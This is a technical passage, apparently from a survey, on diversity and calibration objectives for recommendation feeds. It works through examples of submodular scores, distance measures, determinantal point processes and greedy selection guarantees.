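Moving the weights inside the root restores the 70/30 split. The score becomes √(0.7n) + √(0.3m), or √0.7 × √n + √0.3 × √m. The weights on √n and √m are now the square roots of the interests, and squaring them gives back 0.7 and 0.3. More generally, scoring each topic t by w_t^(1 − a) × n_t^a gives topics places in proportion to their weights w_t, for any a between 0 and 1.

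Relevance scores also act as weights, so a designer can count a reader's interests twice. If the ranking model gives each politics post a relevance of 0.7 and each science post 0.3, adding up the square root of each topic's total relevance already produces a feed of 70 percent politics and 30 percent science. If the designer also multiplies each root by the reader's interest in the topic, politics rises to 93 percent. With a logarithm, relevance doesn't affect the split, because log(0.7n) is log n plus a constant, where n is the number of posts on the topic. Without weights outside the logarithm, the feed splits evenly.

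The calculation also assumed that good items never run out. In practice, the tenth-best post on a topic is usually less appealing than the best. Peng and colleagues show that if the chance that the i-th best item satisfies the person falls in proportion to 1/i^α, even the plain sum gives topics places in proportion to w_t^(1/α) for long lists. If α is 0.5, the split is again 84 and 16, because a topic's total relevance grows like the square root of the number of items taken from it. Taking the square root of that total, with the interests inside, gives 64 and 36. The same formula can produce a feed narrower or broader than the reader's tastes, depending on how deep the supply of good items is, so a designer has to measure the resulting split.

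### Calibrated recommendations

*Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018) aims for a list that matches the proportions of a user's tastes. Its example is a film fan who prefers romance to action by 70 to 30. In the MovieLens data, the most popular film in a genre is only about 2.1 times as likely to be played as the tenth most popular, while this person is 2.33 times as likely to choose romance as action. The tenth romance film is therefore more likely to be played than the most popular action film, so the most accurate list of ten is all romance and ignores the person's taste for action.

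Steck compares the genre distribution p of the films a person has played, which can give recent films more weight, with the genre distribution q of the recommended list. A film in several genres counts partly towards each. He uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure, to calculate how far q is from p.

C(p, q) = sum over genres g of p(g) × log(p(g) / q(g))

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. It is infinite if the list omits a genre the person has watched, so Steck mixes 1 percent of p into q before comparing them. For the romance fan, a list with six romance and four action films has a divergence of 0.021, one with eight and two has 0.028, and an all-romance list has 1.13. The divergence is highest for lists that drop an interest altogether, and when two lists are equally far off, it is slightly lower for the more balanced one. It is also sensitive to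 small interests, so cutting a genre from 2 percent to 1 percent raises it more than cutting one from 50 to 49.

An earlier measure with some of the same properties comes from Vargas, Baltrunas and colleagues (2014), in *Coverage, redundancy and size-awareness in genre diversity for recommender systems*. It uses the binomial distribution to compare how often each genre appears in a list with how often it would appear in a random draw. Steck credits the measure with treating small genres and unbalanced lists sensibly, but notes that its value for a perfectly matched list depends on the person and on the list's length. A perfectly matched list of ten items scores 0.00054 for someone whose tastes split 60 to 40 and 0.00020 for someone whose tastes split 70 to 30, so an average over many users would mean little.

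To build the list, Steck reorders the output of an existing recommender so as to maximise

(1 − λ) × (total relevance) − λ × C(p, q),

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of calibration. This is closely related to coverage. The part of C that contains only p is the same for every list, so for a fixed number of places, minimising C means maximising the sum of p(g) × log q(g). That is the weighted logarithm, the curve that divides places in proportion to interests, and Steck shows that it is submodular.

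He tested the method on about 10 million high ratings by 140,000 MovieLens users, counting each rating as a play of the film. He hid 1 percent of these plays and measured recall, the share of hidden films that the recommendations recovered.

| λ | Recall, top 10 | Divergence, top 10 | Recall, top 50 | Divergence, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.209 | 0.677 | 0.464 | 0.185 |
| 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.274 | 0.464 | 0.141 |
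| 0.95 | 0.121 | 0.065 | 0.453 | 0.037 |
| 0.99 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.417 | 0.009 |

In the top ten, a moderate λ removed 60 percent of the divergence and lowered recall by 5 percent, but calibrating as far as possible more than halved recall. Longer lists have more room, so at 50 films even λ = 0.95 lowered recall only slightly. Documentaries made up about 3 percent, on average, of what the worst-served tenth of users had played, but almost none of their top 50 before the reordering. The test counted a film as a miss if a user would have enjoyed it but never came across it, so it could not show whether people would prefer the calibrated lists.

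Calibration is a different goal from diversity. If the only genres are romance and action, the most diverse list is half of each, whatever the person likes, while a calibrated list matches the person's own mix. A calibrated list contains nothing from genres the person has never tried, so a reader who has only opened politics posts gets only politics. Steck acknowledges that this may keep users in their filter bubble. He proposes mixing the person's genre distribution with one that gives every genre some weight.

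p̄(g) = β × p₀(g) + (1 − β) × p(g)

If there are four genres, p₀ weights them equally and β is 0.2, the target for the romance fan becomes 61 percent romance, 29 percent action and 5 percent for each of the two unwatched genres. Steck recommends this extension for practical use but left it out of his experiments. Past viewing alone can't settle what β should be, because β determines how much of the feed should go to genres the person has shown no interest in.

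A short history makes the target uncertain. Nine comedies out of ten films are much weaker evidence of a 90 percent taste for comedy than ninety out of a hundred, but the basic method treats both histories alike.

Calibration can also cover categories other than genre. Steck suggests adding a separate calibration term for languages, or for films versus television series. Shivaswamy (2023), in *ExCalibR*, also from Netflix, considers the balance between popular and highly personalised shows. He finds that exact optimisation gives a better trade-off between relevance and calibration than Steck's method of adding one film at a time.

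### Readers whose attention fades

A list can contain the right number of films from each genre and still be badly calibrated, because people look mostly at the top. Suppose a list has seven romance films and three action films, and attention falls off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down the list. If the action films come last, they get 11 percent of the attention. If they come second, fourth and eighth, they get 30 percent.

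Steck had allowed for such weights in his measure, but the submodular argument needs a set function, and a set has no order. Kleinberg, Ryu and Tardos (2023), in *Calibrated Recommendations for Users with Decaying Attention*, take up this case. Each position has a weight that never increases down the list, the weights add up to 1, and q(g) is the total weight of the positions that hold genre g. They score the match between q and the person's tastes with

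G(p, q) = sum over genres g of √(p(g) × q(g)).

This is the square root with the weights inside, applied to attention instead of the number of places. It reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when q equals p. For the romance fan, a list with all the attention on romance scores 0.84, and one with attention divided equally scores 0.98.

The formula belongs to a larger family. For a concave function h that never decreases, Kleinberg and colleagues define the overlap as the sum of h(q(g)) / h′(p(g)), where h′ is the slope of h. The slope of each term with respect to q(g) is h′(q(g)) / h′(p(g)). When q equals p, this is 1 for every genre, so shifting attention from one genre to another can't increase the overlap. If h(x) = x^a, each term is proportional to p(g)^(1 − a) × q(g)^a, the general rule for proportional places.

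In the same way, a logarithm for h would give Steck's p × log q. Kleinberg and colleagues avoid the Kullback-Leibler version because its value can be positive for one list and negative for another, so it has no clear meaning to prove that an algorithm reaches some fraction of the best possible score. With the square-root version, filling the list from the top, one place at a time, reaches at least two thirds of the best score if each item belongs to a single genre.

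They also argue that a system should calibrate every session rather than let an unbalanced evening average out over a month. They cite a user study in which the quality of a recommender's results changed people's opinion of it within about 15 minutes. That study varied the quality of results in general, so it supports calibrating every session only if people notice a missing genre as quickly as they notice bad recommendations.

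## Measures built on similarity between items

Coverage functions need topic labels or, in the facility location version, the whole pool of available items. Other measures need only a distance or similarity score for each pair of items on the list. A system can compute these scores from the words of two articles, the genres of two films or the overlap between two items' audiences.

For the seven posts, we can keep the similarities from the facility location example, which are 0.5 for two posts on the same topic and 0 for two posts on different topics. We define distance as one minus similarity, so two politics posts are 0.5 apart, and a politics post and a science post are 1 apart.

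### Average distance

Intra-list distance is the average distance over all pairs of items on a list. Ohsaka and Togashi (2023), in *A Critical Reexamination of Intra-List Distance and Dispersion*, describe it as arguably the most frequently used diversity objective. Posts A, B, C and D score 0.5, while posts A, B, E and G score 0.92 because only one of their six pairs shares a topic. Lists of equal length rank the same whether their distances are averaged or summed.

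The sum is supermodular, so it does not have diminishing returns. A new item adds its distance to everything already in the feed, and therefore adds more to a longer feed. D adds 0.5 to a feed that holds only A, and 1.5 to a feed that holds A, B and C. Arenas, Merkl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Query Answering Under Volume-Based Diversity Functions* that near-copies can score well as a result. If the feed holds A and E, an exact copy of A is at distance 0 from A and 1 from E, so it adds 1 to the sum, as much as E added when it joined A.

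The average is neither submodular nor supermodular, because the gain from adding a post can rise or fall as the feed grows. Adding B to an empty feed gains nothing, since one post has no pairs. Adding B to a feed containing only A raises the average by 0.5, but adding it to a feed containing A and E lowers the average from 1 to 0.83.

Maximising the average also pushes items to the extremes. Suppose each article has a leaning, a number that places it on a political scale from 0 to 1, and the distance between two articles is the difference in their leanings. Sort four articles by leaning and call the gaps between neighbours g₁, g₂ and g₃. Three pairs of articles span the first gap, four span the middle one and three span the last, so

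sum of distances = 3g₁ + 4g₂ + 3g₃.

The gaps add up to at most 1, so the sum of pairwise distances is largest when the middle gap spans the whole scale. That feed has two articles at 0 and two at 1, for a total of 4, while four evenly spaced articles reach only 3.33. Velikonivtsev, Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Challenges of Generating Structurally Diverse Graphs*, found the same clustering at the ends when they optimised the positions of points on a line.

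The problem remains in two dimensions. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2025), in *Measuring Diversity*, placed 16 points in a square with sides of length 1. Placing four points on each corner gives an average distance of 0.91, the highest possible, while an even four-by-four grid gives 0.71.

Relevance and a limited supply of items can hide this fault. Gollapudi and Sharma (2009), in *An Axiomatic Approach for Result Diversification*, scored a list of k items by

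(k − 1) × (total relevance) + 2λ × (total distance),

where λ sets the importance of variety. The factor k − 1 keeps the two parts in balance, because a list has k relevance scores but k(k − 1)/2 pairs. They used this score to reorder results from a commercial product search engine. For the query "cd player", the engine's top ten had seven Sony products and three other brands. The reordered ten had four Sony products and six other brands.

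### Minimum distance

Dispersion is the smallest distance between any two items on the list. A list with two copies of the same item scores zero, and adding near-copies can't raise the score.

However, the smallest distance does not reflect how far apart the other pairs are. The seven posts cover only three topics, so any four of them include two on the same topic, and all 35 possible four-post feeds have a dispersion of 0.5. A feed of the four politics posts therefore has the same dispersion as a feed of A, B, E and G.

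Dispersion is neither monotone nor submodular. Adding B to a feed of A and E lowers it from 1 to 0.5, while adding B to a feed of A, C and E leaves it at 0.5. B's marginal gain therefore rises from −0.5 to 0 when the feed also contains C.

Ohsaka and Togashi tested how far the two measures agree, using film ratings from MovieLens, magazine reviews from Amazon and two artificial sets of 1,000 points each. For the real data, they calculated distances in two ways, from the users who had interacted with each item and from the items' genres or categories. They built lists of 2 to 128 items for one measure, adding at each step the item that raised it most, and then scored those lists on the other measure. The table shows the average score as a share of the score of a list built for the other measure. The ellipse is one of the artificial sets.

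| Data and distance | Minimum distance of lists built for the average | Average distance of lists built for the minimum | Average distance of random lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, users | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| MovieLens, genres | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Amazon, users | 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| Amazon, categories | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Points in an ellipse | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

Lists chosen to maximize average distance contained items that were nearly or exactly the same. In the ellipse, the chosen points formed two groups at its ends, about 1.8 apart, with almost no distance inside each group. Lists chosen to maximize the minimum distance did well on both measures, except in the ellipse, where they missed many of the distant pairs. In the last column, a random list of films also reached 88 percent of the best intra-list distance when the distances came from genres. A high intra-list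 distance in a published experiment is therefore weak evidence that people saw varied lists.

Ohsaka and Togashi also built a compromise, which replaces each distance d with

√(2 − 2 exp(−d² / 2σ²))

and averages the results. This curve levels off, so once two items are well apart, moving them further apart gains little. With a large σ the measure behaves like the average, and with a small σ like the minimum.

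They then recommended 50 films to each of 2,800 users, choosing films by a mix of relevance and variety. The compromise and the minimum gave similar results on average, but with the minimum, variety differed more from user to user. This is probably because the minimum drops to zero as soon as two films on the list have the same features. Adding more films cannot change it after that, so relevance alone decides the remaining places.

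### Maximal marginal relevance

Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed a rule for picking items one at a time. Given the list S so far, the next item is the one with the highest value of

λ × rel(i) − (1 − λ) × (largest similarity between i and any item in S),

where rel(i) is the item's relevance and λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the rule sorts by relevance. Carbonell and Goldstein suggested that people searching a new subject start with λ around 0.3 to see its range, then refine the query and move to about 0.7. In a pilot, five undergraduates searched documents with this rule and with plain relevance ranking, without knowing how the two methods worked. Four of them chose the new rule for a final task, although they found plain ranking better for looking at related documents. Five people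 are too few to settle which ranking is better.

With λ = 1/2, the rule ranks items by relevance score minus largest similarity. It picks A first, then E, which scores 0.5 compared with 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for B. B and G then tie at 0.3 and take the last two places, so the feed is A, B, E and G, the same four items as under the sum of square roots.

The two methods diverge on longer lists because the deduction doesn't build up. Once A is in the feed, every other politics post loses 0.5, however many politics posts the feed already contains. The next picks would be C at 0.2 and D at 0.1, ahead of the second science post at −0.1. Once each topic has a post in the feed, the rule therefore goes back to sorting by relevance. *Vector Retrieval with Similarity and Diversity* (2024) also gives an example in which relevance determines most of the rule's choices.

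An item's score under this rule never rises as the list grows, since its largest similarity to the listed items can only stay the same or increase. The sum of the scores still isn't a set function, despite this resemblance to diminishing returns, because it depends on the order in which items are picked. Suppose an article on carbon taxes has a similarity of 0.7 to an article on taxes and 0.7 to one on climate, which have a similarity of 0 to each other. The deductions total 1.4 if the order is taxes, carbon taxes, climate, and 0.7 if it is taxes, climate, carbon taxes.

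The total can be made independent of order by penalizing each item on the finished list by its largest similarity to any other item there. Suppose three items all have the same positive similarity s to each other. One item alone has no penalty, two have a total penalty of 2s, and three have 3s. Adding the second item therefore lowers the score by 2s, but adding the third lowers it by only s. Submodularity requires that an item's marginal contribution never increase as the list grows, so this function is not submodular.

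Adding up the similarities instead of taking the largest one restores diminishing returns. The score is then

total relevance − β × (sum of s(i, j) over all pairs in S),

where β sets the size of the penalty. Each new item pays for its similarity to everything already there, and that cost can only grow as long as no similarity is negative. *Large-Margin Learning of Submodular Summarization Methods* (2011) describes a submodular score for summaries with a penalty of this kind. *AdaGReS* (2025), on choosing passages of text for a language model to read, points out that the usual cosine similarity can be negative, which breaks the property. The score also isn't monotone. With β = 1, the four politics posts in order add 0.9, 0.3, −0.3 and −0.9, for a total of 0.

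This submodular penalty ranks lists of equal length in the same order as the supermodular sum of distances. A list of four has six pairs, and each distance is one minus a similarity, so the sum of distances is 6 minus the sum of similarities. If all articles are equally relevant, both scores are highest for the political feed with two articles at each extreme. Submodularity therefore doesn't guarantee that the highest-scoring list of four is sensible.

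Some methods use diversity measures that aren't submodular. *MUSS* (2025) uses a sum of distances and reports slightly worse results with the original largest-similarity rule. *MiA-Signature* (2026), which also chooses text for a language model, deliberately includes a variety term that isn't submodular. That term mostly breaks ties, and the proof that the method comes close to the best possible score covers only the rest of the objective.

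### Determinants

A determinantal point process is a probability model that makes sets of similar items unlikely. YouTube has used one to diversify its recommendations. The probability of a list is proportional to the determinant of a matrix that holds the similarity between each pair of items, with 1s on the diagonal. For two items with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², so it is 1 for unrelated items and 0 for duplicates.

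If each item is an arrow of length 1, and the similarity of two items is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, the determinant is the squared volume of the box that the arrows span. Adding an item multiplies the determinant by the squared distance from the tip of its arrow to the flat space that the other arrows span. As the list grows, that space never gets smaller, so the distance never increases. The logarithm turns the multiplication into addition, so the gain from adding a given item never increases as the list grows, which makes the logarithm of the determinant submodular.

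| List | Determinant | Change in logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | |
| A, B | 0.75 | −0.29 |
| A, B, C | 0.5 | −0.41 |
| A, B, C, D | 0.31 | −0.47 |

Each change is lower than the one before, as submodularity requires, but all of them are negative, so the logarithm of the determinant can fall as the list grows.

In practice, designers also account for relevance by multiplying each similarity in the table by the relevance scores of its two items. This multiplies a list's determinant by the square of each listed item's score. With the seven posts' relevance scores, the four-post list with the largest determinant is A, B, C and E, at 0.032, just ahead of the four politics posts, at 0.029.

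Mironov and Prokhorenkova found a case where the determinant rises when two items become more alike. The two items have similarities of 0.6 and 0.7 to a third, and 0.2 to each other. Raising the 0.2 to 0.3 raises the determinant from 0.278 to 0.312. Both items resemble the third, so their arrows must lean toward its arrow. If their similarity to each other were about −0.15, the three arrows would lie in one plane and the volume of the box would be zero. Raising the similarity from there makes the box larger until the similarity reaches 0.42, the product of 0.6 and 0.7. This doesn't contradict submodularity, which is about adding items, not changing them.

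### What a good measure should satisfy

Mironov and Prokhorenkova turned such examples into three axioms. Increasing any distance must increase diversity (monotonicity, which here differs from the monotonicity of a set function). Replacing a unique item with a copy of another item on the list must lower diversity (uniqueness). Small changes in distances must cause only small changes in the score (continuity). None of the 14 existing measures they checked satisfied all three. Average distance fails uniqueness, while the minimum distance and the determinant satisfy only continuity.

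Mironov and Prokhorenkova constructed two new measures that satisfy all the axioms, which shows that the axioms don't contradict each other. One is the sum of the largest distance between any two items, the largest product of pairwise distances among any three items, and so on up to the full list. In the political feed, a list with two articles at each extreme scores 1, because any three articles include two at the same position, which makes the product 0. Four evenly spaced articles score 1 + 0.22 + 0.02 = 1.24. Both measures are NP-hard to compute, meaning that no known method is fast on large collections, but a short list has few groups to check. Mironov and Prokhorenkova left open whether a measure that satisfies the axioms can be fast on large collections.

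Their results have limited relevance to submodular functions. They compare only collections of the same size, whereas submodularity describes what happens when a collection grows. They also exclude submodular functions that don't depend on pairwise distances, such as topic coverage. A topic count would fail the first axiom even if the axioms applied to it, because the distance between two politics posts can increase without changing the number of topics.

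Gollapudi and Sharma had proved a stronger negative result for scores that combine relevance and distance. They listed eight requirements:

- Multiplying all relevance scores and distances by the same number doesn't change the best list.
- Making the chosen items more relevant and further apart, and the others less so, doesn't change it either.
- Any set can be the best one, given suitable scores and distances.
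- The best list of k items is part of the best list of k + 1.
- A set's score doesn't depend on the relevance of items outside it or the distances between them.
- Adding an item never lowers the score.
- The score takes account of relevance.
- The score takes account of distance.

"An Axiomatic Approach for Result Diversification" proposes eight axioms for functions that score sets of results, and proves that no function satisfies all eight. The paper's weighted sum of relevance and distance fails only stability, which requires the best set to keep all its items when it grows by one. Suppose items X and Y are 1 apart, while P, Q and R are 0.9 from each other and 0.5 from X and Y. If all five are equally relevant, the best pair is X and Y, but the best three are P, Q and R. This matters for a feed that grows as the reader scrolls, because the system can't take back posts the reader has already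 seen. The submodular web search objective from Agrawal's group also fails stability, so submodularity doesn't guarantee it.

Gollapudi and Sharma also considered scoring a set by its smallest relevance plus a multiple of the smallest distance between its items. They say this measure fails only consistency and stability, but it also fails monotonicity, because adding an item can lower either minimum.

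In 1992 the economist Martin Weitzman published a measure, developed with biological species in mind, that was meant to avoid the faults of both the sum and the minimum. A single item scores 0. The score of a larger set is the highest total that can be reached by removing one item and adding its distance to its nearest neighbour to the score of the remaining set. Adding a copy of an item therefore leaves the score unchanged. Weitzman suggested that a new item should ideally add exactly its distance to the nearest existing one, which would imply submodularity.

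Arenas and colleagues proved that the measure is not submodular in general. Their example has four items, a, b, c and d. Item b is at distance 1 from c and from d, and all other pairs are at distance 2. Adding d raises the score of {a, b} from 2 to 3 and the score of {a, b, c} from 3 to 5, so d adds more to the larger set.

The measure does become submodular, apart from a detail about the empty set, when the distances come from a tree of categories. Arenas and colleagues show that it then equals, up to a constant, the total length of the branches that the chosen items reach. This is a coverage function with branches in place of topics. The distances between the seven posts come from such a tree, with a branch of length 0.5 for each topic and another of length 0.5 for each post. The first post on a topic adds 1 to a feed's total, and each further post on that topic adds 0.5.

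## Choosing the list: the greedy algorithm and its guarantee

After a designer chooses a function that scores whole lists, the system has to find a high-scoring list in the moment before the feed appears. With seven posts and four places, it could score all 35 possible lists, but with 1,000 candidates and ten places there are about 2.6 × 10²³, too many to score in that time.

No fast method is known that finds the best list in every case. Even the simplest coverage problem, picking the k articles that together mention the most topics, is NP-hard, as Feige notes in *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover*. A method that solved every case of it quickly would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Coverage is one kind of submodular function, so maximising submodular functions in general is at least as hard, and systems therefore look for a good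 list rather than the best one.

### One post at a time

The greedy algorithm starts with an empty list and keeps adding the item with the largest marginal gain until the list is full. The table shows the algorithm applied to the seven posts, where each topic's score is the square root of its total relevance.

| Post | Gain, step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, politics 0.9 | 0.949, picked | | | |
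| B, politics 0.8 | 0.894 | 0.355 | 0.355 | 0.355, picked |
| C, politics 0.7 | 0.837 | 0.316 | 0.316 | 0.316 |
| D, politics 0.6 | 0.775 | 0.276 | 0.276 | 0.276 |
| E, science 0.5 | 0.707 | 0.707, picked | | |
| F, science 0.4 | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| G, sport 0.3 | 0.548 | 0.548 | 0.548, picked | |

The feed is A, E, G, B, the same four posts that scored highest of all 35 lists. The greedy algorithm finds the best list here because each post has only one topic. Within a topic, it is always best to take the most relevant posts first, and each additional post adds a smaller gain. The best list of four therefore consists of the four largest gains across all topics, which are the ones the greedy algorithm picks. Agrawal, Gollapudi and colleagues proved a similar result in *Diversifying Search Results* for their web search objective when every document belongs to one category.

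The greedy algorithm also suits a feed that grows as the reader scrolls, because the greedy list of five items always begins with the greedy list of four.

Choosing ten posts from 1,000 this way takes at most 9,955 gain calculations. Leskovec and Kanatsoulis teach a shortcut called lazy greedy that usually needs far fewer. Under a submodular function, an item's gain can only fall as the list grows, so an old gain is an upper limit on the current one. After picking A, the system recalculates the gains of B, C and D, which drop to 0.355 or less, and then that of E, which stays at 0.707. The old gains of F and G are below 0.707, so the system can pick E without recalculating them. The run takes 14 calculations instead of 22. If the function weren't submodular, an old gain could be too low and the shortcut could miss the best item.

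### How far greedy can fall short

The greedy algorithm can miss the best list when items overlap. Suppose six questions matter about a pension reform, and three articles answer questions {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {2, 3, 4, 5}. The list has room for two articles. The greedy algorithm takes the third article first because it answers the most questions, four. Either of the others then adds only one more, for a total of five. The first two articles together answer all six.

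Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that the loss can never be very large if the function is monotone, submodular and zero for the empty list. The proof is short. Let O be the value of the best list of k items, and let S be the greedy list after some number of steps. Imagine adding all k items of the best list to S. The result contains the best list, so by monotonicity it is worth at least O. By submodularity, none of the k items adds more on the way than it would add to S directly, and none of those gains is larger than the gain of the item that the greedy algorithm picks next. Therefore

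O − f(S) ≤ k × (gain of the next greedy pick).

Each pick closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to O. The gap starts at O, and after k picks it is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ × O. So

f(greedy list) ≥ (1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ) × O ≥ (1 − 1/e) × O,

where e is about 2.718 and 1 − 1/e is about 0.63. For short lists the guarantee is a little better, at 75 percent for two places, 68 percent for four and 65 percent for ten. The same argument works if the greedy list is longer than the list it is compared with. Twenty greedy picks are worth at least 86 percent of the best ten.

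With two places to fill, the greedy algorithm can do as badly as its 75 percent guarantee allows. If there are eight questions and three articles that answer {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {3, 4, 5, 6}, all three tie for first pick. If the system takes the third, its two picks answer six of the questions, while the first two articles together answer all eight.

The proof needs all of its conditions, so it does not apply to several scores in use. The sum of distances is supermodular, not submodular. The logarithm of the determinant and relevance minus summed similarity are both submodular, but they can decrease as the list grows.

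A much better general method is unlikely, because Feige proved that no fast algorithm for the coverage problem can improve on the 1 − 1/e guarantee by even a small fixed margin unless P = NP, which would mean that all NP-hard problems of this kind have fast solutions. More computation can raise the guarantee for a short list. Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978), in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, analysed methods that try every possible set of q starting items and complete each one greedily. For four places, trying every first post raises the guarantee from 68 to 78 percent, and trying every first pair raises it to 88 percent. Each step multiplies the computation by roughly the number of candidates. They also proved that no algorithm using a comparable amount of computation can guarantee more.

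These percentages apply only to the score. If the function favours a lopsided feed, as the square root does when the interest weights are outside it, a greedy list with the best possible score is lopsided too.

### Limits per topic or author

Platforms may also want a hard rule, such as at most two posts per topic or one per author. The sets allowed by such a rule form a matroid, which has two properties. Every subset of an allowed set is also allowed, and if one allowed set is smaller than another, some item from the larger set can be added to the smaller one without breaking the rule. Limits per topic have the second property because the larger set must have more posts than the smaller one on at least one topic, so the smaller set still has room there. When every item belongs to exactly one group and each group has a limit, the matroid is called a partition matroid. A minimum, such as at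 least one science post, lacks the first property because removing the only science post breaks the rule. If the feed always has four posts, though, a designer can restate this minimum as at most three posts on other topics.

The greedy algorithm can respect limits by skipping items that would break them, but its guarantee drops to one half (Fisher, Nemhauser and Wolsey, 1978). Suppose a feed shows one post from each of two authors. The first has written one post about the budget and another about schools, and the second has written only about the budget. If the system starts with the first author's budget post, the second author's post adds nothing, and the feed covers one subject when it could have covered two.

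Vondrák (2010), in *Submodularity and Curvature*, describes the continuous greedy algorithm, which restores the 1 − 1/e guarantee under any matroid. It raises the fractions of many items in tiny steps, then rounds them to a real list. The original version is slow, but for partition matroids Ene and Nguyễn (2017), in *Nearly-linear Time Algorithms for Submodular Maximization*, came arbitrarily close to the same guarantee with a number of calculations that grows almost in proportion to the input.

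Such limits are useful to news aggregators. In *Diversity maximization under matroid constraints*, Abbassi and Thakur (2013) maximised the average dissimilarity of documents while limiting how many could come from one category, such as one news channel. Their algorithm was the first for this problem to guarantee a constant fraction of the best possible value.

### Curvature

The worst case of 63 percent needs items that can become worthless once others are on the list. Curvature measures how close a function comes to that. For a monotone submodular function it is

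c = 1 − the smallest ratio of (an item's gain on top of other items) to (its gain alone).

An additive function has curvature 0, and the topic count has curvature 1, since a second politics post adds nothing to the count. Vondrák credits Conforti and Cornuéjols with the tighter guarantees for the greedy algorithm. For a function with curvature c, these are (1 − e⁻ᶜ)/c if the only limit is the length of the list and 1/(1 + c) under a matroid constraint.

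| Curvature | Limit on length only | Any matroid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

As the first row shows, greedy finds the best list when the score is a plain sum of relevance. With at most two posts per topic, sorting by relevance and skipping posts that would break the limit gives A, B, E and F, the highest total the limit allows. Under the square-root score for the seven posts, D loses the largest share of its value when the other posts are already in the list. It adds 0.775 on its own but 0.183 after the other politics posts, so the curvature is 0.76 and greedy is guaranteed at least 70 percent of the best possible score.

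Puthiya Parambath (2019) argues in *Re-ranking Based Diversification* that most re-ranking methods maximise a concave or linear function of a plain sum, usually added to relevance, and that adjusting the trade-off between relevance and variety amounts to adjusting the curvature. The paper lists the function g(x) that each of eight methods applies.

Two of the eight entries, for methods by Onuma and others and by Su and others, are 1/x or a multiple of it. This function is convex on positive numbers, not concave as the paper says, since it falls by 1/2 from x = 1 to 2 but by only 1/6 from 2 to 3. As a result, Onuma's objective is not submodular as the paper writes it, which is R + 1/R, where R is the total relevance of the list. Submodularity requires diminishing returns, but an item with relevance 1 adds 0.5 when R is 1 and 0.83 when R is 2.

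The entry for maximal marginal relevance is also wrong, since the largest similarity to other items on the list isn't a plain sum. The binomial measure of Vargas and colleagues is doubtful too, because it multiplies two terms, and a product of submodular functions need not be submodular. The common form fits the other four methods, including Puthiya Parambath's own, so it describes about half of the methods listed.

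The link between curvature and variety is likewise narrower than the paper suggests. In its experiment on a million MovieLens ratings, higher curvature gave less accurate and more varied lists, but all the functions belonged to one family, xᵃ applied in the same way. The link can fail between families. A single square root over all seven posts has a curvature of 0.86, higher than the 0.76 of the version with a root for each topic, but its best list is the four politics posts. Curvature measures how much of its value an item can lose to other items, whether or not those items are similar to it.

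### An exact method for another objective

Ashkan, Kveton and colleagues (2014), in *DUM*, changed the problem so that a greedy method solves it exactly. They published a later version in 2015 as *Optimal Greedy Diversity for Recommendation*. Their objective multiplies each item's relevance by the diversity it adds when its turn comes, and sums the products:

sum over positions of (gain in diversity) × (relevance).

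The method sorts all items by relevance, goes down the list once and keeps each item that adds any diversity. With the topic count as the measure of diversity, it keeps A, E and G from the seven posts. With limits of two for politics and one each for science and sport, it keeps A, B, E and G.

Sorting by relevance is optimal because it maximizes the total gain of the items above every relevance cut-off at once. In any order, the gains of the items above a cut-off add up to at most the diversity of those items as a set, because mixing in items from below the cut-off can only reduce their gains. Sorting puts the items above the cut-off first, so it reaches this maximum. The objective is the sum of these totals over all cut-offs, because an item with relevance 0.9 counts at every cut-off up to 0.9.

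The film example in the paper shows how the list length adjusts to the available films. A viewer wants either action or comedy. The method recommends *Inception* (action, score 0.8) and *Kindergarten Cop* (both genres, 0.6) when the other candidates are weaker films in one genre each. If an Indiana Jones film (both genres, 0.9) replaces *Kindergarten Cop* among the candidates, the method recommends only the Indiana Jones film.

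In one study, 34 paid online workers completed 200 tasks in which they picked a genre and looked for a matching film on each of four lists. They found one on 84 percent of the lists from this method, compared with 70.5 percent of those from the best of three settings of a rule that sums relevance and diversity. They called the film a good recommendation in 77 percent of cases for this method and 64.5 percent for the rule. In a second study, workers judged whether a list suited two people with different favourite genres, and the method scored 74.5 percent against 64.9 percent. Both tests reward covering particular genres with popular films, which the method is built to do, so they are weak evidence of how satisfied people would be with such lists in daily use.

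The method's output also depends heavily on the diversity function. With square roots in place of the topic count, every post adds some diversity, so the method keeps all seven in order of relevance, with political posts in the top four places.

### When order matters

For readers who stop early, the relevant property is ordered submodularity, introduced by Kleinberg and colleagues. They proved that, for functions with this property, appending the item with the largest gain at each step achieves at least half of the best possible value.

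The proof starts from the best list and swaps in the greedy items one at a time from the top. By ordered submodularity, each swap lowers the list's value by at most what the greedy algorithm gained at that step. Those gains add up to the value of the greedy list, so all the swaps together lower the value by at most that much. Since the swaps end with the greedy list, the best value is at most twice the greedy value.

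The greedy algorithm's guarantee cannot be raised above half of the optimum. Suppose there are two films and two equally common types of viewer. Impatient viewers look only at the first film and like only film 1, while patient viewers look at both and like only film 2. Either film in first place satisfies half of the viewers, so the algorithm may put film 2 first. The impatient viewers then never see film 1, and the list satisfies only half of the viewers, whereas the opposite order would satisfy everyone.

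### Learning interests from clicks

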